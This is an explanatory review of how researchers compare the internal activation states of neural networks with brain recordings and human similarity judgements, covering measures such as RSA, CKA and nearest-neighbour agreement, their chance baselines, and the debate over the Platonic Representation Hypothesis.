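# Do the internal states of neural networks correspond to human cognitive codes?

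## What an activation state and a cognitive code are

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units that learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between them. When a trained network receives a photograph or a sentence, each unit takes on a value, and the pattern of values determines the network's output. A person looking at the same photograph also has a pattern of activity in the nerve cells of the brain. Neuroscientists, psychologists and computer scientists compare the two patterns to find out whether networks sort the world internally as people do.

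*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) traces the comparison to John Locke, who considered whether anyone could tell if two people experienced the same colour differently. Nobody can compare two people's experiences directly, but an approach that the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman took in 1970 compares the relations among each person's experiences. For example, researchers can ask whether both people find orange closer to red than to blue without matching their experiences of orange. Much of the work on networks and brains also compares relations in this way.

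A network's states can resemble human cognitive codes but capture only the distinctions that helped with its training task, rather than how the world actually is. They can also reflect the world accurately without resembling human codes.

### From one input to a table of numbers

A network processes its input in layers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Each unit in the first layer multiplies some of these numbers by learned weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative result with zero. Each later layer does the same to the outputs of the layer before it. The activation state at a layer is the list of numbers its units produce for one input. A layer with 1,000 units produces 1,000 numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with 1,000 axes. Language models split text into short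 pieces and have a state for each piece at each layer, so a researcher who wants one state per sentence has to choose one piece's state or average several.

A single state reveals little, so researchers feed in many inputs and stack the resulting states into a table. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) define this table as a matrix with one row for each input and one column for each unit. Each row holds the layer's whole response to one input, and each column holds one unit's responses to all the inputs. Most of this research needs "representation" to mean the way the rows vary with the input.

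The same kind of table can describe a brain, with neurons or patches of tissue as the columns. This table is incomplete because instruments record only part of a brain's state, whereas researchers can copy every number out of a network. Researchers must therefore always infer a person's cognitive code, the internal format in which the person distinguishes or groups things, from recordings or behaviour.

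### Measuring the human side

Electrode recordings are the brain measurements closest to the activity of single units in a network. According to *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2012), a fine electrode in the cortex picks up the spikes of individual neurons next to its tip, the pooled spiking of small populations within 100 to 300 micrometres, and slower signals from synapses up to 3 millimetres away. But electrodes reach few neurons. The monkey recordings in *A modular semantic-structural pipeline for visual decoding from primate spiking data* come from 15 electrode arrays in three visual areas of two macaques, which viewed more than 20,000 photographs. That dataset is large by the field's standards, but it samples a tiny fraction of the cells involved, and the sample may be skewed because electrodes may favour certain classes of neuron. Surgeons need a medical reason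 to open a person's skull, so human recordings come from patients. Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, recorded 287 neurons in 13 patients who lay awake during operations and listened to sentences.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain of a healthy volunteer and measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* estimates that a voxel of 1 to 1.5 cubic millimetres contains 16,000 to 24,000 neurons. The Natural Scenes Dataset, which *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* analyses, has voxels 1.8 millimetres on a side. At the same density, each would contain about 93,000 neurons. The dataset has one scan every 1.6 seconds, from eight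 people who each saw 9,000 to 10,000 photographs.

Because a voxel averages over so many cells, quite different changes in single neurons can produce the same change in it, so nobody can work backwards from voxels to what individual cells respond to. The blood signal is also an indirect trace of neural activity. Logothetis describes experiments in which it stayed strong after the neurons had stopped spiking, and he concludes that it can fail to distinguish excitation from inhibition. Olman (2023) points out in *What multiplexing means for the interpretation of functional MRI data* that activity in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, depends on the eye alone for only the first 50 to 80 milliseconds. After that, signals from the rest of the brain mix in, so much that researchers can identify an image a volunteer is imagining in front of a blank screen. Many vision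 networks pass signals in only one direction, so a mismatch between such a network and a voxel may come from the brain's feedback rather than from a difference in how the two analyse the picture.

Researchers can collect similarity judgements without a brain scanner. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) contains the largest collection, in which 12,340 people saw sets of three objects and chose the odd one out. Their 4.70 million answers concern 1,854 objects and cover well under one per cent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets. Choosing an odd one out implies that the other two belong together, so the combined answers show which objects people treat as alike. They don't show where or when in the brain the likeness arises. Each judgement also follows many other processes, including naming,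 memory and deciding, any of which could lead a person to put two objects together.

All of these data are noisy. The same person gives different brain responses to the same picture on different days, and no model can predict the part that changes at random. Researchers therefore use the agreement between repeated measurements to estimate a noise ceiling, the best score that any model could reach. In the scans of Hebart and colleagues, the ceiling reached 80% of the variance in early visual areas for averages over 12 repeats, and was lower for single presentations. For the odd-one-out task, where guessing gives 33%, the ceiling was about 68% because people disagree with one another. A model of the judgements got 64% right, close to the most that a single model of everybody could achieve. When the same person saw the same triplet again after a short interval, the answers agreed 86% of the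 time, so much of the apparent noise across people comes from stable differences between them.

### Three strengths of correspondence

Two systems with tables for the same stimuli can match in several ways. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three: the individual units respond alike, the states have the same geometry, or a linear map can recover one system's responses from the other's. A linear map predicts the response of each unit in one system as a weighted sum of the responses of the units in the other.

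A toy system with two units and three stimuli shows the difference. The table lists three changes to the system and the comparisons under which each changed system still matches the original.

| Change | Cat | Dog | Truck | Cat–dog distance | Cat–truck distance | Still the same by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0) | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | 3 | units, geometry, linear map |
| Swap the two units | (0, 3) | (1, 3) | (0, 0) | 1 | 3 | units, geometry, linear map |
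| Rotate by 45 degrees | (2.1, 2.1) | (1.4, 2.8) | (0, 0) | 1 | 3 | geometry, linear map |
| Multiply the second unit by 10 | (3, 0) | (3, 10) | (0, 0) | 10 | 3 | linear map |

Matching units is the strictest comparison. It disregards only the order of the units, which is arbitrary in a network. After the rotation, no unit behaves like any original unit, because each now mixes two of them. But the distances between stimuli, which researchers call representational geometry, stay the same. Rotations, mirror images and constant shifts of all states don't affect a comparison of geometry, and uniform enlargement doesn't affect the common scores either. In the last row the geometry changes, and the cat is now closer to the truck than to the dog. A linear map can still recover everything by dividing the second unit by ten. Reversible stretching, shearing and rotation don't affect a comparison that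 allows linear maps.

Researchers disagree about how much a comparison should ignore. Klabunde and colleagues report one argument for ignoring every reversible linear change, which is that the network's next layer could undo it and leave the output the same. Kornblith and colleagues object in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) that some of these changes affect training. With the usual random starting weights, rotating a network's activations doesn't change the range of paths its learning can take, but stretching them does. Also, if a layer has more units than the experiment has stimuli, some linear map will fit almost any table perfectly, so researchers fit the map on some stimuli and score it on others. Ignoring rotations can also be wrong, because in some word models each axis has a meaning, such as a scale from dark to bright, that a rotation would erase.

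Muttenthaler and colleagues give an example in which the similarity of two systems depends on the measure used. In one system, 99% of neurons encode signal A and 1% encode signal B, and in the other the proportions are reversed. The two score as identical under linear regression, because they hold the same information, but as very different under a comparison of distances, because most of their activity represents different signals.

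Wu and colleagues tested which similarity scores detect known differences between networks. They grouped 35 vision networks, all trained on the same images, into families by design and training method. A good score should be higher within a family than between families. The gap between the within-family and between-family averages, in units of their spread, was 3.95 for a comparison of geometry and 3.59 for one that matches units. Linear prediction separated the families less well. A good linear fit between a network and a brain is therefore the easiest of the three results to get, since networks of quite different design can predict each other well. With fMRI, the strictest test can't be applied to single neurons, because the columns of the table are voxels.

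### Reading information out and using it

Suppose a network's state consists of two numbers. The first records whether a picture shows an animal, the second records whether it was taken outdoors, and the output depends only on the first. A researcher can tell without error from the second number whether the picture was taken outdoors, but the network doesn't use that number, so changing it would not change the output.

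The standard tool for reading facts from states is a probe, a simple classifier or regression that learns to predict a chosen fact from activations. The probe is not part of the network, so its success shows that the information is available in a simple form, but not whether later parts of the network use it. Testing that requires changing the state and observing the output. Recordings from brains have the same limit. Jamali and colleagues trained a classifier to guess which of nine categories of meaning a word belonged to, such as food or animals, from the firing of 48 neurons. It was right 36% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. This is good evidence that the firing varies with meaning, but it doesn't show what the patients' brains did with that variation.

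Information theory describes how much information an activation state could provide about the input. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a toss that always lands heads has none. Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, in this case how much an activation state narrows down the input. It does not depend on the format of the information. A layer that computes a fixed function of its input cannot contain more information about the scene than the pixels did. If a probe easily detects "dog" in a late layer but not in the pixels, the layers in between have rearranged the information and probably discarded much of the rest.

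A neural code can be called optimal only relative to a task, a distribution of data and a quantity to minimize. Suppose a weather station reports sun on half the days, cloud on a quarter, and rain and snow on an eighth each. If it sends one binary digit for sun, two for cloud and three each for rain and snow, its messages average 1.75 digits, which equals the entropy of the weather and is the lowest average possible. Where all four conditions are equally common, the same code averages 2.25 digits, worse than a code that uses two digits for every condition. If the aim is to minimize the longest message instead of the average, the two-digit code is better in both places. And if the listener only wants to know whether the sun is out, one digit is enough. A brain uses energy for its activity and has to serve a whole life, while a network trained to label photographs was penalized only for wrong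 labels. Their codes could therefore differ even if each were the best possible for its own situation.

### Human-like and accurate

A state is veridical if it distinguishes conditions of the world that really differ and preserves the relations between them. A state can be veridical, humanlike, both, or neither.

| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Like people | States for cats lie apart from states for dogs | Two equal lines with arrowheads at their ends, pointing in on one and out on the other, produce states for different lengths, as they do in a human viewer |
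| Unlike people | A network with a suitable camera has states that follow the polarisation of light, the direction in which the waves vibrate, which people hardly perceive | A dog photograph with a faint added pattern that no person notices produces a state for an ostrich |

The drawing with the arrowheads is the Müller-Lyer illusion, and it shows why human data cannot settle questions of accuracy. A network that shares the illusion agrees fully with people but is wrong about the lines, and finding the error requires measuring them. In the polarisation case, a comparison with human judgements would count an accurate state as a defect or miss it entirely. Whether evolution or training tends to favour veridical states is a separate dispute. The labels also do not apply to a whole system, because the same network can be accurate about colour and inaccurate about length.

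### When a state represents something

In machine learning, "representation" is a convenient word for an internal encoding. Philosophers require more, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) sets out their requirements. A state must do more than vary with something in the world. Dogs may reliably cause a certain pattern of activity, but so may a horse in poor light, and so does the pattern of light that a dog casts on the eye. If the state meant whatever causes it, it would mean "dog, or horse in poor light", and producing it in response to the horse would not be a mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. A theory of representation has to allow for misrepresentation, in which a state represents a dog when no dog is there.

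One family of answers, associated with Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, appeals to function. The state means "dog" because its function is to respond to dogs, and it malfunctions when it responds to the horse. On Millikan's version, the function comes from evolutionary history. Donald Davidson describes a difficult case for this version, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact copy of a man. The copy has the right organisation but no history, so it is unclear whether its thoughts mean anything. Nicholas Shea replies that they mean nothing at first, but gain meaning as the copy interacts with its surroundings, learns from feedback and settles into habits that work. Learning and design can supply functions, as evolution can.

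That reply could also apply to networks, which have a training history though no ancestors. It also sets a standard of evidence. Someone who claims that a network state represents dogs would have to show that the state varies with dogs, that later layers use it, that this helps explain why the network identifies dogs correctly, and that the state's misfiring helps explain particular errors. Landau and Keren argue that similarity scores between systems do not meet this standard on their own. Two systems can arrange their states in similar ways without that arrangement determining what either set of states is about.

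## Comparing which things each system treats as similar

Researchers can compare the geometry of two systems even when their units don't correspond, so they can compare a network with a brain, or one measuring instrument with another. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a study in which Cichy and colleagues compared magnetic recordings from people's heads with fMRI scans and with electrode recordings from macaques, all for the same 92 pictures. About 101 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the pattern of distances in the magnetic signal resembled that of the primary visual cortex. At about 132 milliseconds, it resembled that of the inferior temporal cortex, the late visual area that carries object identity. No sensor outside the skull corresponds to a single neuron, so the researchers could not have made this comparison unit by unit.

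### Three scores

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed for neuroscience in 2008, works on distances. Researchers give both systems the same n items and, within each system, compute the distance between the states for every pair. This yields two lists of n(n − 1)/2 distances, and RSA is the correlation between the lists. Distances in a brain and in a network have different scales, so researchers usually correlate the ranks. For m pairs without ties, the formula is

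RSA = 1 − 6 Σ δ² / (m(m² − 1)),

where δ is the difference between a pair's rank in one system and its rank in the other. Here is an example with four items, where rank 1 marks the closest pair.

| Pair | Person's rank | Network's rank | δ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog–cat | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Dog–car | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Dog–truck | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Cat–car | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Cat–truck | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Car–truck | 2 | 1 | 1 |

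The squared differences add up to 4, so the score is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89. Both systems group the two animals together and the two vehicles together, but they differ on which of these pairs is closer and on whether the truck is farther from the cat or the dog.

Rotating the network's axes cannot change this score. If x and y are the states for two items and Q is a rotation, the new distance is ‖Qx − Qy‖ = ‖Q(x − y)‖ = ‖x − y‖, because a rotation turns the arrow between two points without changing its length. The cat and the dog in the previous section's toy system therefore stayed 1 apart after the rotation. Klabunde and colleagues note that any change that preserves the table of distances or similarities also preserves the score.

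Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing networks. It starts from similarities instead of distances. Subtract from each unit its average over all items, so that the states lie around zero. Then, for each pair of items, multiply the two states unit by unit and add up the products. The sum is positive when the two states deviate from the average in similar directions and negative when they deviate in opposite ones. If K is the resulting table for one system and L the table for the other, then linear CKA is

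CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where the sums run over all pairs, including each item with itself. This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, read as long lists of numbers. It runs from 0 to 1.

In practice RSA and CKA usually give different numbers. But Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that they are largely the same method once RSA includes a centring step. The squared distance between items i and j is

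Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ.

Centring D means subtracting from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adding back the mean of the whole table. Kᵢᵢ is constant along a row and Kⱼⱼ is constant down a column, so both cancel and only −2Kᵢⱼ remains. The factor −2 is the same for both systems and cancels in the cosine, so the cosine between two centred tables of squared distances is exactly CKA. In the toy system, the squared distance between cat and dog is 1, their row means are 3.33 and 3.67, and the overall mean is 4.44. Centring gives 1 − 3.33 − 3.67 + 4.44 = −1.56, which is −2 times 0.78, the entry for cat and dog in K. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, reports that the equivalence also holds for nonlinear versions of both methods. The equivalence does not hold for the rank correlation in the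 example above. Stretching the long distances more than the short ones keeps every rank the same, so RSA by ranks stays at 1 while CKA can fall.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score ignores everything except who is close to whom. For each item i, list its k nearest neighbours in one system, Nᵢ, and in the other, Mᵢ. The score is the average share of neighbours that the lists have in common:

mutual nearest-neighbour score = (1/n) Σ |Nᵢ ∩ Mᵢ| / k.

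With k = 1, the person and the network in the example score a perfect 1, since each animal's nearest neighbour is the other animal and each vehicle's is the other vehicle. With k = 2, they score 0.875, because the truck's second-nearest neighbour is the dog for the person and the cat for the network.

The three scores can differ on the same pair of systems. The examples below use each score to compare the original toy system of cat, dog and truck with two of its altered versions.

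| Change to the toy system | RSA (ranks) | Linear CKA | Nearest-neighbour score, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate by 45 degrees | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiply the second unit by 10 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

### Why unrelated systems score above zero

A raw similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated systems would score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) calculated this baseline for the common measures in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Suppose two unrelated systems have p and q units, and the data are whitened, so that each unit has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the other units in its own system. With infinitely many items, the covariance between a unit in one system and a unit in the other would be zero. With n items, it is a small random number whose square averages 1/(n − 1). Squares are never negative, so they don't cancel when added,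 and their sum over all pq pairs of units averages pq/(n − 1).

The numerator of CKA is this same sum, up to a constant. After the division, two random systems with p units each score about p/(p + n − 1) for n items. With 1,000 items, that is 0.09 for systems of 100 units, 0.50 for 1,000 units and 0.91 for 10,000 units. Larger networks tend to have wider layers, so their CKA with any other network rises even if they have learned nothing in common. The units of a real layer vary together, which lowers the baseline. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the average chance score is the geometric mean of the two layers' effective dimensions, divided by n − 1. A layer's effective dimension is roughly the number of independent directions that share its variance.

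Width also inflates the score when two systems really are similar. If the number of items stays fixed while both systems gain more and more independent units, all items end up almost equally far from one another in both systems, so the two tables of distances match almost perfectly. Gröger and colleagues prove that in this situation CKA approaches 1 even if the systems share only part of their signal. Brain recordings add another bias because electrodes reach few neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, point out that the usual corrections to CKA account for the limited number of stimuli but not of neurons.

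The nearest-neighbour score has a much lower baseline. If two systems are unrelated, their lists of an item's k nearest neighbours are in effect random draws from the other n − 1 items. The lists share k²/(n − 1) items on average, so the average score is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,000. This baseline does not depend on the number of units, but it can still be high when there are few items. In the four-item example with k = 2, unrelated systems would average 0.67, which makes the score of 0.875 less impressive.

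The choice of layers can also inflate similarity scores. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network should match which layer of another, so many studies compare all pairs of layers and report the best score. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 give 768 pairs. If the chance scores were independent draws from a bell curve, the best of 768 would on average be a little over three standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 4 only about one. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but it still grows with depth. Gröger and colleagues simulated networks that contained only random numbers, and the best CKA score was systematically higher with 128 layers than with 2.

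Their correction works for any measure. They shuffle the items of one system, so that its state for the dog might sit opposite the other system's state for the truck, and recompute the score. Repeating this 200 times or more shows what scores arise without any real correspondence. They take a threshold τ that only 5% of such scores exceed, and convert the observed score s into

corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ),

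or zero if s is below τ. A raw CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. For the best layer pair, they apply each shuffle to all layers at once, search all pairs again and keep the best, so that the threshold includes the benefit of searching. Correcting each layer pair separately and then choosing the best would leave some of the inflation in place.

Shuffling also exposes weak evidence. In the four-item example, the network's states can be assigned to the items in 24 ways. Two of these, the true assignment and the one that swaps dog and cat, reach a correlation of 0.89, so a correlation that high from four items could easily arise by chance. Even when few shuffled assignments score as high as the true one, the result shows only that the systems are related in some way, since two networks that both sorted photographs by brightness would also pass this test.

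### Measures that disagree

Even with the baseline removed, the choice of measure can decide the result. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) compared small networks with recordings from the frontal lobes of monkeys. Both did the same kind of task, attending to either the colour or the motion of a display and ignoring the other. CKA, linear prediction and two other measures ranked the networks differently. Whether the networks resembled the recordings more than altered copies of the recordings did also depended on the measure.

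The same researchers then ran a test without networks, starting from random noise and adjusting it step by step to make it more similar to real recordings. In one of the colour-and-motion datasets, the adjusted noise reached a CKA close to 1, but a classifier was much worse at telling whether the monkey was attending to colour or motion from the noise than from the neurons. In another dataset, the score needed before the noise carried most of this information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six similarity measures, so no general threshold separates good scores from bad ones.

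CKA behaves this way because it gives most weight to the directions in which the states vary most. Suppose that 90% of the variance in some recordings follows the motion on the screen, 10% follows the monkey's choice of what to attend to, and a model reproduces only the first part. The CKA between them is 0.9/√(0.9² + 0.1²), or 0.994, so losing one of the two variables entirely lowers the score by less than 1%. Rescaling or duplicating features also changes their weight, which is why, according to a theorem in *Contravariance Theory* (2026), even networks that meet an exact criterion of alignment need not have a raw linear CKA of 1. Procrustes distance measures the difference that remains after rotating one set of states to match the other as closely as possible. In the experiments of Cloos and colleagues, it was sensitive to the directions with less variance much earlier than CKA was. For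 the dataset in which they optimized both scores together, a high Procrustes similarity guaranteed a high CKA, but not vice versa.

These failures come from data built to exploit a measure, and CKA does better on ordinary networks. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 vision networks on 20 datasets to find which measures give high scores to networks that classify pictures alike and make the same errors. CKA and Procrustes distance did best. Linear prediction, the usual measure in neuroscience, tracked behaviour only moderately. The study compared the networks' behaviour with each other's, not with people's, so it does not show that CKA would pick out the network that behaves most like a person.

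Comparisons with people and monkeys are less consistent still. Brain-Score is a public benchmark that ranks vision networks by their similarity to primate brains and behaviour. In *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) compared 69 of its tests across 80 networks and found an average correlation of 0.198 between tests. The two networks at the top of the overall ranking came 71st and 75th on the neural tests alone, because the overall score averages neural and behavioural results and the behavioural ones vary more. Some disagreement is expected, since the tests use different brain areas, animals, pictures and tasks. But it means the choice of test determines which network counts as the most brain-like. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, Williams recommends that neuroscientists report several measures and warns against treating prediction as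 similarity.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola, draws on comparisons of many networks. It proposes that as networks become more capable, they converge on one shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, pictures and text are the shadows, and a capable enough network would infer the reality that produces them.

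Huh and colleagues gave three arguments for expecting this. First, each task a network must perform rules out some ways of arranging its states, so fewer arrangements work for a thousand tasks than for ten. Second, if a best arrangement exists, a larger network is more likely to get close to it, whereas small networks reach different approximations. Third, deep networks tend to find simple solutions among those that fit their data, and this tendency may be stronger in larger networks, which would lead them to the same solution.

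None of the arguments guarantees convergence on reality. The argument from tasks depends on which tasks people choose. A network trained on a thousand tasks, none of which involves the polarisation of light, need not represent it. The argument from size assumes that the same arrangement is best for networks with different training goals. The argument from simplicity assumes that what is simple for one design is simple for another.

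Their evidence came mostly from the nearest-neighbour score. Among 78 vision networks, those that solved the most benchmark tasks were the most similar to one another, while the weaker ones differed both from these and from each other. To compare vision with language, Huh and colleagues gave vision networks 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, gave language models the captions, and compared the ten nearest neighbours of each item. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision networks. The highest scores were about 0.16, some 16 times the chance level for a single pair of layers, but on average fewer than two of an item's ten neighbours matched. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*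 that Huh and colleagues had found only "a very weak trend" with CKA.

Ramidi and Scharp describe evidence that the agreement is strong enough to use for labelling pictures. Schnaus and colleagues tried to match a vision network's categories to a language model's words, without any examples of correct matches, by finding the assignment that best lined up the two sets of distances. In a test with ten categories, the resulting classifier labelled 51.1% of pictures correctly, where guessing would give 10%.

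### What remains after correction

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of pictures and captions, this time applying their correction. They tested 204 pairs of networks, combining language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) with vision networks from five families. The networks' widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of items to eight times that number, so chance levels differed greatly between small and large networks.

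The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for the nearest-neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. The networks matched in which items were neighbours but not in how far apart those neighbours were. A version of CKA that counts only short distances showed no alignment after correction. Comparisons of video networks with language models gave the same pattern. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods and not on a shared global geometry. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, because a shared global geometry implies shared neighbourhoods but not the reverse. It is also consistent with the main evidence from Huh and colleagues, which was about neighbours.

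Shi and colleagues object that the correction itself can remove a global trend. The threshold for a best layer pair depends on the layers with the highest chance scores. These layers have the largest effective dimension, but they need not be the ones where the two networks agree. For example, a small model's best CKA might be 0.30 with a threshold of 0.05, while a large model's best is 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20 because of some other, higher-dimensional layer. The corrected scores are 0.26 and 0.25, so the correction turns an increase into a slight decrease.

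They found this in real models. The table gives the correlation between model size and the highest CKA with vision networks for four families of language models.

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where raw CKA grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families. A version of CKA whose chance level is already zero also showed the trend. Gröger and colleagues' correction still prevents false reports of similarity between unrelated networks, as intended. But the loss of a trend after correcting a maximum is poor evidence against global convergence.

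The positive evidence for global convergence is fragile too. The LLaMA and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few for a reliable trend. How the data are prepared matters even more. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before scaling each state to length 1. When Shi and colleagues only scaled the states, the trends in the BLOOMZ family halfway through the network reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for the nearest-neighbour score. Neighbourhood agreement therefore also depends on such choices. All these language models date from 2022 and 2023, so the results do not cover the far more capable models of 2026.

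Researchers also disagree about what larger tests show. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of items and found that neighbour agreement between vision and language collapsed unless k, the number of neighbours compared, grew in proportion. Koepke and colleagues concluded that the networks share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues confirmed the drop with everyday photographs. With k = 10, the median score fell from 0.091 for 256 pictures to 0.0085 for 16,384. But adding pictures also brings the ten nearest neighbours closer, so the larger test requires finer distinctions. A photograph of a dog on a beach may have various animals as its neighbours among 256 pictures, but only other dogs on beaches among 16,384. The score expected by chance fell even faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so agreement rose from about twice the chance level to about 14 times.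 Vision and language networks thus share broad groupings much more than fine ones, but they do share some fine ones.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important difference between similarity measures is whether they depend on distances, not whether they are local or global. Comparing the nearest-neighbour score with CKA mixes the two differences, because the nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores distances. It joins all the items in each system into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counts the branches that the two trees share. This score kept its upward trend after correction, but the trend flattened when the lengths of the shared branches also had to agree. The trend for shared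 neighbours flattened in the same way when their distances had to agree. On this account, networks converge on which items are related, at every scale, but much less on how strongly they are related.

However, the tree captures less global structure than it appears to. It must include the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the branches that vision and language models shared. The tree score therefore mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1. The remaining branches, which join separate clusters, overlapped more than chance in nearly all pairs, but no trend with model size has been established. Shi and colleagues also tested whether the networks might share one ordering of distances but stretch it differently. Allowing any stretch that preserves the order explained only about 0.1% or less of the remaining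 mismatch, so a simple change of scale does not account for the disagreement about distances.

Bangachev and colleagues propose an explanation for why networks agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They suppose that each network describes an item as a sum of a few attributes, such as "animal", "furry" and "outdoors". An item has the same attributes in every network, but how much each attribute counts depends on the network's design and training. A dog and a cat share many attributes, so they end up close together in every good network, but the exact distance depends on whether "furry" counts for more than "animal". To test this, they used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each state as a combination of a few features out of thousands. The rewritten states usually agreed better across networks than the originals. Agreement between language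 models was also higher for common words than for rare ones, and the shortfall shrank roughly with the square root of a word's frequency, as the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size. This suggests that part of the disagreement between networks is estimation error, which more data would reduce.

### Whether brains share what networks share

Similarity among networks doesn't guarantee similarity to people, so Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner tested for both in *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025). They broke the states of many vision networks, with different designs and training goals, into separate dimensions. They then measured how well other networks reproduced each dimension, and how well human fMRI responses to the same pictures did. The dimensions that recurred across networks were also the ones that best matched the brain. Reducing a network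 to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain, so most of what is specific to one network contributes little to that similarity.

In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for whole networks. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset and measured similarity by linear prediction, after reducing every network to 300 dimensions so that width could not affect the result. The more similar a network was to the one that classified photographs best, the better it predicted the volunteers' brain responses. In the higher visual areas that respond to bodies, the typical network reached roughly 60% of the noise ceiling. In the networks that matched both the best classifier and the brain, nearby states also varied in fewer independent directions.

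Both studies support the view that networks and human vision share a common core that does not depend on a particular design, but they do not show what causes it. Accurate networks resembled both one another and the brain. This could be because networks and brains had found the best way to handle natural pictures, or because training on photographs that people took and labels that people chose had pushed all the networks in the same direction. Because voxels are so coarse, fMRI may detect the broad dimensions that all networks share but miss finer ones that only some networks share with the brain.

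### Convergence and truth

Landau and Keren separate two readings of the Platonic hypothesis. On the modest reading, networks converge on the statistics of whatever produced their data. On the stronger reading, they converge on the structure of reality itself, much as some philosophers of science hold that successful theories do. The scores in this section compare one system's similarity table with another's, not with the world, so they bear only on the modest reading.

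Ramidi and Scharp accept that networks share a good deal of structure but reject the Platonic conclusion. They suggest three other sources for the shared structure. The training algorithms may impose it, since most networks learn by similar methods. It may reflect how human brains process information, since people wrote the text and took the pictures. Or it may be local to human surroundings on Earth, in which case the networks could accurately represent the things people encounter without representing anything universal. The test with Wikipedia captions illustrates the second possibility, because a caption records what a person thought worth mentioning about a picture. If a language model groups captions as a vision network groups pictures, the match may reflect human interests as much as the structure of the scenes.

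These explanations make different predictions. If the algorithms impose the structure, networks that learn by very different methods should diverge even when trained on the same data. If the structure comes from people, networks trained on data that people did not select, such as recordings from automatic cameras or radar, should agree less with language models than networks trained on holiday photographs. If the structure reflects the world, the distances between the networks' representations should agree with independently measured relations, such as the sizes of objects or their positions in a room.

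## Predicting visual cortex from networks, and networks from visual cortex

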